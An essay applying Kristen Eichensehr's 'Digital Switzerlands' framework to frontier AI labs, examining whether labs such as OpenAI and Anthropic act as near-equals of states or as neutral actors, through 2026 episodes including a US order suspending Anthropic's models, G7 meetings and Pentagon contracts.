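# Kristen Eichensehr's "Digital Switzerlands" and frontier AI labs as geopolitical actors

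## What Eichensehr argued about technology companies and states

"Digital Switzerlands" refers to the idea that large technology companies are on a par with states and neutral among them. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed the idea in a 2017 speech about companies like his own, and the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr examined it at length in 2019. It raises questions that now also apply to frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The questions are whether a government can simply give these companies orders, whether they owe their home government more than they owe other governments, and what entitles them to refuse that government.

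Eichensehr studies foreign relations, national security, cybersecurity and international law. Harvard Law School hired her from the University of Virginia in July 2025 (Harvard Law School, 2025). In *Digital Switzerlands*, published in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, Eichensehr (2019) asked how much of technology companies' description of themselves is true.

### From cooperation to a "Digital Switzerland"

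Eichensehr begins her history with companies that did what governments asked. In the early and mid-2000s, American technology firms moved into China and complied with demands to censor and to hand over data. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities the email records of two dissidents, who both went to prison, one for ten years. At a congressional hearing in February 2006, a House member accused Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco of "sickening collaboration" with Beijing. After the attacks of September 11, many American companies also gave US intelligence agencies informal help that no law required, often because officials had appealed to their patriotism.

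In January 2010, Google announced that it had lost intellectual property in an attack from China, and that the attackers had apparently wanted access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if this meant leaving the country. Eichensehr treats this as the first significant public challenge by one of these companies to a foreign government. But Google never directly accused the Chinese government. In March it began redirecting Chinese users to uncensored search in Hong Kong, and a few months later, with its licence up for renewal, it replaced the automatic redirect with a link. By 2018 it was working on a censored search engine for China, and it seems to have halted the project only after criticism from outside and from its own staff.

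The quarrel with Washington began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance. Early reports claimed that the National Security Agency and the FBI were tapping the servers of nine American internet companies through a programme called PRISM. The companies vehemently denied it. They also had a new commercial reason to resist the government publicly, because customers now favoured companies that resisted over those that cooperated. Within days Google asked the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance for the right to publish how many secret orders it received. Facebook, Microsoft, Yahoo and LinkedIn brought challenges too, and a compromise in January 2014 let them all disclose more. In the same period, Microsoft brought several lawsuits, and in 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI get into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino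 attackers.

Smith described a role for technology companies beyond this resistance in a keynote on 14 February 2017 at the RSA conference, a gathering of the computer security industry. He said the technology sector needed to become "a trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland", with two commitments. Companies would protect customers everywhere, whatever the company's home country, and would not help any government attack customers anywhere.

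Scott Charney, another Microsoft executive, had compared the company to Switzerland in 2016. He reasoned that when one country attacks another, Microsoft sees one customer attacking another and has to "be Switzerland". Google's leaders had called their search engine a digital Switzerland years before that, but they meant neutrality between media companies and advertisers, not between governments.

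### Two claims, and what she makes of them

Eichensehr separates the phrase into claims of parity and neutrality. Parity means that companies are on a par with governments rather than subordinate to them. Neutrality means that a company does for its home government only what it would do for every government. She deliberately made "Switzerlands" plural because she thought the companies were more like independent states that happen to behave alike than like the cantons of a single country.

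Eichensehr is wary of the companies' claim to be "Digital Switzerlands", which she calls "undoubtedly self-interested". She concludes that the concept is "aspirational" and may remain so. She accepts that the companies have some of the practical power of states, and she describes them as supplemental sovereigns, meaning that they govern individuals alongside the state without being states. But they fail the formal tests of statehood. She is even warier of their claim to neutrality. The companies have their headquarters in the United States and are subject to the law wherever they operate, and a neutral posture can become complicity, as Switzerland's did in its dealings with Germany during the Second World War.

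Eichensehr's argument has two limits that matter when applying it to AI. It concerns how companies deal with governments and mostly leaves aside how they treat their own users. It also probably holds only for firms in the United States and Western Europe, where, she reasoned, a company that defies its government risks regulation but not nationalisation. Many possible penalties are harsher than regulation but milder than nationalisation.

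Eichensehr answers only tentatively whether the world is better for having such companies. They can shield people from governments, but they are also another layer of power over those people, and their users cannot vote them out. She asks whether companies that want the standing of sovereigns should also meet public-law values, the standards that people expect of governments, such as accountability, transparency, due process and the protection of privacy and security. She also offers a triangle model, with companies, governments and users at its corners, which predicts that companies will resist governments, broadly, when they can credibly claim to be on their users' side.

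### Why not the East India Company?

Private companies have held enormous power before. The British East India Company made laws, collected taxes and waged war in India, and large oil companies such as ExxonMobil still have great influence. Eichensehr identifies three features that together distinguish technology companies from these others and may allow them to play the Swiss role. She has not assessed how well each feature fits AI labs.

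First, the companies aspire to be global rather than national. Shell and BP embraced their national origins, and defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin served governments and took sides. Eichensehr borrows the journalist David Sanger's description of the technology companies as seeing themselves as loyal to their customers first and to individual governments second. The criterion also excludes companies that a state partly owns or directs, so she leaves out Chinese firms such as Tencent, where Beijing has pushed for an ownership stake and a role in decisions.

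AI labs partly meet this condition. They sell across borders and open offices abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *How US heavyweights can help grow the Swiss AI sector*, though an office shows where a company recruits and is little evidence of its loyalties. The same labs also do business with the US military. In early 2026 the Pentagon was finalising an agreement with OpenAI while it took action against Anthropic, as commentators at the University of Oxford (2026) pointed out. In its military work, a lab looks much more like Lockheed Martin than like the companies Sanger described.

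Her second feature is that the companies have users, not only customers. People use Facebook and Google search without paying. They do pay Microsoft and Apple, but they then depend on them for years and trust them with sensitive information, which makes the relationship closer and more constant than a series of purchases. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit this description very well, perhaps better than word processors did, since people bring them medical worries and half-written letters, often without paying. The description fits less well when a lab sells its models to other businesses or to government departments. Someone whom an agency monitors with the help of a model is neither a customer nor a user of the lab that built it, so they can't protest by cancelling an account.

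Eichensehr also argues that technology companies rely on attraction rather than extraction. The powerful companies of earlier eras often went abroad to extract natural resources. They made deals with foreign governments and had little need for the local population to like them, and some used force. Technology companies depend on what political scientists call soft power, because people have to want their products. Critics such as Shoshana Zuboff argue that companies that depend on personal data are extractive too. Eichensehr takes this objection seriously but thinks their power is different in kind, partly because users can leave.

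An objection like Zuboff's is stronger against AI labs than it was against the companies of 2019. Labs do depend on attracting users, and a dissatisfied user can try a rival chatbot within minutes. But labs train their models on vast amounts of text and images, much of it by people who may never have used the product. A writer in that position can't take her work back by closing an account, so the freedom to leave doesn't answer the objection in her case.

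The case for calling a company a digital Switzerland depends on all three features together, so the label fits a lab's consumer business fairly well but not its government business.

### How readers received the article

The first substantial response to "Digital Switzerlands" was Madison's *Fucking with the Magic* (2019). It reviewed a draft, before the journal published the final text, for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Its title quotes what Viacom's president shouted at Google's Eric Schmidt on hearing how precisely Google could measure advertising. Madison uses "magic" to mean the mythology through which scholars and policymakers think about technology companies.

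He dismisses Smith's slogan as, on its face, a "primitive and laughable" appeal to the notion that technology companies can be apolitical. He admires Eichensehr for spending little time on the metaphor and using it to work out when companies will cooperate with governments and when they will resist. He also credits her with the pragmatic point that an individual facing a government may do better with another large institution in the way than with rights alone.

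Madison then raises the most serious charge against the article, that it defends the corporate status quo. On this reading, state-like companies are about the best arrangement available, antitrust action against them is dangerous, and the public should settle for better corporate behaviour. Madison calls this reading a mistake and prefers to see the article as a first step towards rethinking statehood and governance, but he gives little argument for his view. There is better evidence against the charge in the article's conclusion, where Eichensehr concedes that embracing the Swiss idea may strengthen the companies' will and capacity to resist regulation of their power over users. A defender of the status quo would be unlikely to volunteer this, though the concession also means that the worry behind the charge is fair.

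Teachers soon began assigning the article. A spring 2019 course on the politics of the internet, whose reading list appears in H2O's *Internet & Society* (2019), assigned the introduction and conclusion and asked students whether a company can be neutral in the way a country can. The course notes describe Eichensehr as arguing for a model in which platforms stand between states and individuals, which overstates how much the article advocates that model.

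Other scholars had already disputed the premises. Eichensehr cites Andrew Keane Woods, who argued in 2018 that technology firms pose no serious threat to state sovereignty. David Post thought Smith's speech echoed the 1990s belief that cyberspace lies beyond the reach of territorial governments. Eichensehr answers that Smith wanted the companies, not cyberspace itself, to be the neutral country.

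### What she has said about AI, and who has used her phrase

The 2019 article contains little about AI. Eichensehr recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's AI work for a Pentagon targeting programme, some resigned, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. She offers the episode as an example of principle and profit coinciding, because a company may go along with the commitments of important employees to keep them, which helps the business in the long run. In her conclusion, she also warns briefly that selling AI to militaries might end the pursuit of neutrality.

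She has since written about related subjects: who is to blame for state-sponsored cyberattacks, how governments screen investments for security risks, and how Congress and the courts check the president. AI does not appear in the titles of her pieces in Harvard Law School's *National Security Law* listing or among the recent topics in her Just Security author profile, *Kristen Eichensehr*.

Eichensehr comes closest to the question of whether an AI company can resist a government through her work with Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia, her co-author on the 2024 article "Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations". Deeks's book on national security AI, *The Double Black Box*, starts from the premise that some of the gravest security decisions are already among the least transparent, and that AI makes this worse. The 2024 article has some bearing on that argument, since it is listed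 among the works mentioned in the episode notes for *The Double Black Box*, a Lawfare podcast interview with Deeks. On 12 November 2025, Eichensehr and Deeks discussed the book at a public event, which the Berkman Klein Center's page describes as a conversation about the book's arguments. Those arguments are Deeks's, however, and they concern how to hold a government to account for its own use of AI.

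In September 2026 Harvard launched a National Security Law & Policy Initiative with Eichensehr as faculty director. Harvard Law School's announcement mentions AI once, as an example of the new technologies that raise questions about executive power. Her remarks in it are about reform proposals and training students. The initiative will focus on Congress and the separation of powers in its first year and on the international legal order in its second.

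Eichensehr does not appear to have publicly applied her framework to frontier AI labs or commented on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Nobody else seems to have called the AI labs "Digital Switzerlands" either, though a passing use in a blog post or preprint would be easy to miss. One likely reason is that the phrase began as a company's description of itself, and no frontier lab has made it a slogan. Most of the commentary makes similar arguments in other words, and much of it dates from early 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using a defence procurement power to exclude suppliers as security risks.

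According to Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say* (2026), Anthropic was the first company in the United States to be designated a supply chain risk, and the move could change the balance of power between Silicon Valley and the federal government. This is Eichensehr's question of whether technology companies are on a par with governments. Commentators at the University of Oxford noted that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids. They saw its harsher choice as an attempt to rewrite the terms on which frontier AI companies deal with the government in general. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon had yet to explain its legal basis, but the most likely statute would let it exclude a company from certain national security contracts with no notice, no chance to respond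 and very little court review.

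## Parity: whether AI labs deal with states as near-equals

Eichensehr compares technology companies with states, first by what they have and do, and then by the formal definitions of statehood. She found that the companies of 2019 came close to states on the first comparison but did not meet the formal definitions. Much the same is true of the frontier AI labs. In June 2026, the US government got two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter, which showed how much not meeting those definitions can matter.

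### Users, money and public work

Eichensehr first compares companies and states by the number of people their decisions reach. Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users in June 2018, more than the population of China, while Switzerland had just over 8 million people. She grants that a company has much less power over each user than a state has over each resident. She also compares revenue, using a ranking of governments and corporations by the campaign group Global Justice Now. Companies took 70 of the top 100 places. Apple came 25th, several places ahead of Switzerland, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, came 132nd, just behind Israel.

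AI labs have reached this scale quickly. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, more than twice the population of the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the reach of one model at "hundreds of millions of people". In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Alphabet took in $110.9 billion in 2017, so the two labs' combined revenue is roughly what Google's was when Eichensehr was writing. The comparison slightly overstates the labs' size, because annualised revenue projects a recent period over a full year and both companies are growing fast.

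The labs' lead over governments is clearest in research. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion the US government put into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. This comparison excludes military spending and counts investment across the whole industry, so the gap between the government and any one lab is much smaller. But a government that wants the most capable model still has to get it from a company.

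A company's size alone does little to show that it is a near-equal of states. Walmart came 15th in the ranking that Eichensehr uses, well above Apple, but is not regarded as a sovereign. Her better evidence is that technology companies sometimes do a government's work. In 2014 a group of them exposed a spying operation that they traced to Chinese intelligence, and removed more than 43,000 installations of its tools without involving any police force. Much like US federal law enforcement, Microsoft has repeatedly gone to court for permission to seize control of botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

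Anthropic made a comparable decision in 2026 when it first gave Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, to a select group. It later released Fable, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The select group could find and repair flaws in their own software before others could, so Anthropic was in effect deciding whose systems to protect first, a choice a government might expect to make.

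Eichensehr also counts companies' policy proposals as evidence of parity. Microsoft had suggested an international body, with experts from companies and governments, to establish which states were behind cyberattacks. A study that Microsoft funded proposed leaving governments out altogether. The AI labs' recent proposals are also ambitious for companies to make, but most would give governments more to do. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set standards for testing AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a standards body under American leadership.

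Eichensehr's last similarity is that companies, like states, act from both interest and principle. This is weak evidence of parity, since universities and charities do so too, but it describes the labs well. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was objecting on principle to a government order while preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

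### The formal tests

Max Weber defined a state as a community with a successful claim to a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory. Technology companies have no territory of their own. Their headquarters stand on land where some government has that monopoly. Eichensehr then turns to the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who separates four kinds of sovereignty:

- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as a legally independent entity.
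- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from authority within a territory.
- Domestic sovereignty is organised political authority with effective control inside the state's borders.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to regulate what crosses those borders, including information, goods, people and money.

Krasner observes that very few states have had all four. Eichensehr finds that the companies have none, though she thinks they may come closest to the last.

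Eichensehr gives one example that comes close to recognition. In 2017 Denmark appointed a diplomat, Casper Klynge, as "tech ambassador" and posted him to Silicon Valley. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, said the big American technology companies affected Denmark as much as whole countries did and had "become a type of new nations". The appointment gave Denmark a way to talk to these companies, but did not recognise them as states.

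The lab chiefs' reception at the G7 summit in Évian, France, went further than Denmark's gesture. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei sat among the leaders and were "treated as peers". Altman held bilateral meetings with many heads of state, who told him they wanted AI companies as dependable partners. He posed with President Macron in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister usually sits. Axios concluded that the companies are now "the equivalent of nation-states".

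That conclusion goes too far. The heads of Salesforce and of the French company Mistral were also at the lunch, so an invitation was no sign of sovereign rank. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) notes that G7 leaders had held one earlier formal session with business representatives, when Nicolas Sarkozy brought internet executives to Deauville in 2011. Eight years after that session, Eichensehr still found that states did not recognise such companies as sovereign. Altman did not claim that standing either. He told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and "will be governed by the laws of the United States", and urged them not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

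### Agreements with foreign governments

Labs sign agreements with governments, and some of these look like diplomacy. In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. States often use such memorandums with each other when they don't want a binding treaty. Two months earlier, OpenAI had started OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build their own AI infrastructure.

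The first partnership under that programme was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's main local partner is G42, an Emirati technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Company and state are hard to tell apart here, so OpenAI was bargaining with something close to a government.

OpenAI could negotiate over the site, the partners and the services, but the deal also needed Washington's approval. The computers need advanced Nvidia chips, which no one may ship to the Emirates without a US export licence. In *Introducing Stargate UAE* (2025), OpenAI said it had developed the project in close coordination with the US government and thanked President Trump for making it possible. Six months later, the Commerce Department cleared the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for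 G42.

Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* lists infrastructure partnerships and export controls among the ways states are trying to gain control over AI. On this view, a project like Stargate UAE is partly an instrument of American policy, with the lab as its most visible participant. That seems right for the Emirates, where Washington could block the project by withholding approval for the chips. The British memorandum is better evidence of parity, because it committed neither side to much and needed no third party's permission.

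### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order providing for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine advanced models before their release. The review could last up to 30 days, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

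Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find, but it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

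In Krasner's terms, the government took over the kind of sovereignty that technology companies come closest to having. Until that Friday, Anthropic largely decided who could use its models and in which countries. By that evening, the Commerce Department was making that decision, which applied even to Anthropic's own employees. A state would have very little sovereignty left if a neighbour could do this to it.

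Anthropic did have some bargaining power. Politico reported that the administration had first asked it to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that Amodei had resisted. The two sides negotiated after the order, and eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected to meet Amodei at the G7, where the talks might continue. Amodei was therefore seeking permission to sell his product in the same week that he sat at the leaders' table. Late in June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, which suggests that it did not want to go without the model for long. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

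The terms of the settlement were one-sided, though. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring jailbreaks. The government, in return, only lifted the restrictions it had imposed. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. "Approve" implies that Anthropic needed permission, even though the system was voluntary.

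OpenAI had already adjusted by releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman publicly called this "bad news", and the company said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). The administration was reported on 8 July to have cleared the model for general release.

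Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He argues more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licence, but the steps together did because every lab had seen what happened to Anthropic. Commentators elsewhere on the political spectrum agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, described an "involuntary" regime of prior approval as early as June.

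In one respect the labs are worse off than ordinary licence holders, who can usually read the rules and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, and in October it was still unclear which models it covered. A writer for Just Security argued, however, that the president could not impose mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that the courts would stop an attempt to do so. A lab could therefore sue and perhaps win, but it would be suing as a subject of the state and accepting the state's authority by doing so.

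### Treaties and antitrust law

States can restrain each other by treaty. The closest equivalent Eichensehr found among companies was the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018, which more than sixty American and Western European firms, including Microsoft, Facebook and Nokia, eventually signed. They promised to defend all their customers against cyberattacks, whatever the attacker's motives, and not to help any government attack innocent citizens and businesses. Eichensehr cites the journalist David Sanger, who pointed out that the word "innocent" left the firms plenty of room, for example to help with attacks on terrorist groups.

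The AI labs are now discussing a much more demanding agreement. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs set shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but thought OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, was easy to game.

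The two agreements are very different legally. The Tech Accord's signatories agreed not to provide certain services to governments but remained free to compete on everything they sold. Under OpenAI's proposal, competitors would agree to hold back the quality of their main product, and agreements among competitors to restrict what they offer are highly suspect under US antitrust law. AI labs already face this legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement.

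The suit may well fail, since speaking in favour of a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to one. A signed agreement on limits would give future plaintiffs much better evidence. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, which suggests that labs are far from parity with states, since two governments can agree to limit their missiles without anyone's waiver.

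Companies can also ask a government to join them. At a White House lunch on 29 September, AI executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and provides no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The commitment is not legally binding, and a president's endorsement does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust claims, though his signature beside those of chief executives makes the document look a little like a treaty between equals.

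### Bremmer's technopolar world and Woods's reply

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, has made the best-known case that technology companies are geopolitical powers. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarised his 2021 argument that a handful of companies had gained enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. He calls this a "technopolar" order. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) traces this order to two advantages. The companies dominate digital space, which governments do not control, and they supply more and more of the infrastructure that economies run on.

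Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, extended the argument to AI. They argued that outside China a few companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and where, that governments make rules too slowly to keep up, and that most countries lack the money and expertise to build such models themselves. They wanted companies to attend international summits and sign any agreement on AI, but not to have the rights of states, which act on behalf of citizens. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection, at the time, so he might have gained a place at those summits himself.

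Woods had already argued against this view in 2018, in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*. He observed that only some firms resist governments, and that they resist only some governments, some of the time. A year after refusing to help the FBI, Apple built a data centre in China to comply with Chinese law. Woods sees such companies as arbitrageurs, which exploit differences between countries' laws for as long as they benefit. They can make it harder for a state to get its way, but a determined state can always force them to comply or leave. He also argues that the state does not lose when the FBI loses to Apple in court, because the court is part of the state.

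The events of June 2026 favour Woods. Bremmer and Suleyman expected private businesses to determine AI's path for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Washington did. Less than three years later, a Washington department switched off a leading model. They can fairly answer that they were right about the rules, because a state can have the power to stop a company without having a settled way of governing it. The government stopped Anthropic's models with a letter that gave no specific reason, and it later finished a framework for reviewing models but has not published it. Bremmer (2026), in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, still maintains that almost nobody is governing AI.

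Bremmer had also changed his argument by 2025. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he acknowledged that states had struck back with export bans and industrial policy. He worried more about state and corporate power fusing, with a few technology leaders shaping American policy from inside. He still has a good example of a company acting alone. Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink's satellite coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Woods could reply that the US government never ordered Musk to do it, but that reply exposes a weakness in Woods's position. If he counts every act of defiance as something the state chose to tolerate, and every court defeat as a victory for the state, it is hard to imagine what would prove him wrong.

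Woods's most useful point for AI is that the real struggle is among states over which of them controls the companies. *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) recounts how France made Yahoo remove Nazi memorabilia by threatening large fines. A middle-sized country could threaten an AI lab in the same way, but if the lab left, the country might lose access to models that its hospitals and banks rely on. A lab therefore has something like parity with such a country, and sometimes more leverage. But Washington can take that advantage away. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable in June because of a dispute that involved neither them nor their governments. Ross Douthat concluded from the Anthropic order, in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), that once economies depend on American models under American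 regulation, Washington will hold the "on-off switch".

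## Neutrality: whether AI labs treat all governments alike

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order required Anthropic to treat foreigners differently from Americans. But neutrality, the second half of the "Digital Switzerland" idea, concerns what companies do when they are free to choose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly taken sides. All three now openly favour democracies and have supplied AI to the US military.

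### What neutrality asks of a company

Eichensehr defines neutrality as a "most (or perhaps least) favored-nation approach" to governments. The phrase comes from trade agreements, in which a country promises a partner terms as good as any it gives to others. A neutral company refuses the US government anything it would refuse every other government. In the San Bernardino case, Apple told the court that foreign governments would soon demand any tool it wrote for the FBI.

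The companies had a commercial reason to think this way. In 2017 Apple made only about 37% of its sales in the United States, and Alphabet 47%. Most people who were not yet online lived elsewhere, and a company that seemed to work for the US government would have found it harder to attract them as users.

Under a 1907 Hague Convention, a neutral state's territory is inviolable, and countries at war may not move troops or munitions across it. In return, the neutral state must treat both sides equally. For example, it may let them use its telegraph cables, but any restrictions must apply equally to both. Eichensehr finds both parts of this bargain in Brad Smith's 2017 speech. Smith asked governments not to attack private companies or civilian infrastructure, and he promised that the industry would play "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". On her reading of the Tech Accord, the signatories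 should give a user hacked by the US government the same help as a user hacked by Russia.

Eichensehr acknowledges that her comparison of technology companies to neutral states is loose. Neutrality law binds states, and only during international armed conflicts, but the companies wanted to be neutral in peacetime too.

### Two reasons for doubt

Her first objection is that the companies remain American and subject to the law wherever they operate. Sometimes they must either obey a government or leave its market, a choice that Switzerland never faces. Home ties can also affect how a company treats governments even when none has given it an order. In 2018, officials of the American security firm FireEye admitted that they removed American and allied hackers from their customers' systems but did not publicise those intrusions. The firm protected its customers equally without treating the governments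 that attacked them alike.

The second objection is that neutrality can become complicity. During the Second World War, Switzerland carried on "business as usual" with German banks, which let Germany acquire foreign currency and buy essential goods for its war economy. The Swiss government later set up an Independent Commission of Experts to examine the country's conduct. The commission concluded that the law of neutrality had permitted Switzerland to buy German gold, rejecting both the excuse that neutrality required the purchases and the Allied view that it forbade them. A company can likewise follow every rule of neutrality and still help a government do serious harm. Eichensehr gives the example of social media companies' failure to stop Russian agents from using their platforms around the 2016 US election.

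### Project Maven and the warning of 2019

In 2018, after protests from its staff, Google gave up a Pentagon contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Katrina Manson said in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that the project's first chief picked computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to demonstrate the future of war. After the protests, Google published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

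Its rivals took different positions. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Microsoft said it would compete for a Pentagon cloud contract. When a reporter asked Smith whether Microsoft would also provide all its products to China's army, he replied only that it was an issue "we are going to have to work through". The question was awkward for Smith because he had proposed the Digital Switzerland, and a strictly neutral company would have to give both armies the same answer.

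In her conclusion, Eichensehr wrote that sales of AI and other advanced technology to militaries might make companies abandon neutrality, an issue that "may already be on the horizon". Such sales do not in themselves breach neutrality, because neutrality requires only equal treatment. But a company can treat militaries equally only by selling to none of them, which may be untenable as a business, or to all of them, which raises serious questions of security and human rights. A company that rejects both options has to choose among military customers. Eichensehr thought this might lead companies to align themselves with their own government and its allies in ways they had so far avoided.

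### Which militaries the labs serve

The labs have taken sides, as Eichensehr feared they might. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks. According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, they included OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. The department said all eight shared its conviction that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security. The companies might have put this more cautiously themselves, but a company that wanted to seem neutral would hardly welcome the department's statement.

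Google changed its position the most. In February 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration, it removed its promises about weapons and surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained the revision by citing global competition for AI leadership. It wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that it wanted companies and governments that shared its values to create AI that "supports national security". In April 2026, it amended an earlier $200 million agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

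Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand, but Google went ahead. Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff had less power than in 2018 because layoffs had weakened them, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise, and many employees did not know about the deal. The pressure from valued employees that Eichensehr saw in 2018 has become much weaker, at least at Google.

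OpenAI's change was more gradual. In October 2024, it still prohibited everyone from using its technology to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) set out new principles. The company would now consider helping with military targeting, under heightened scrutiny, as long as people exercised appropriate judgment over the use of force. It also rejected any categorical line between offence and defence, because the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose and context. That is a reasonable point about warfare, but OpenAI thereby abandoned the distinction on which Smith based his promise.

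Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of its model Claude. He wrote of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". Anthropic did not object to working for one side, but by then it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over two uses that it refused to allow, which is why it was missing from the list in May.

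### China and the chips

Eichensehr expected military sales to divide a company's customers. The labs have gone further than she warned by also dividing their civilian customers by country. RTÉ has noted that OpenAI's products are unavailable in China. Anthropic already excluded China, and in September 2025 it closed a gap in its rules. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an excluded country, wherever that business operates. The rule also covers companies under Russian, Iranian and North Korean control, and according to The Decoder it was the first of its kind from a major American AI company.

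Anthropic argued that an authoritarian government can force such firms to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. Its policy applied the Swiss complicity objection to business, on the view that a company shouldn't sell to everyone if doing so helps a repressive state. Anthropic also said it feared that these firms would use Claude to build rival models. But Amodei put the revenue Anthropic gave up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party at several hundred million dollars, and a company that was only protecting its business might have looked for a cheaper way to do so.

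The labs' views on chip exports also mix conviction with self-interest. In early 2025 they commented on a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into tiers. According to Meyer (2025), only 18 close allies could import advanced AI chips freely, and even countries such as Poland and Israel faced caps.

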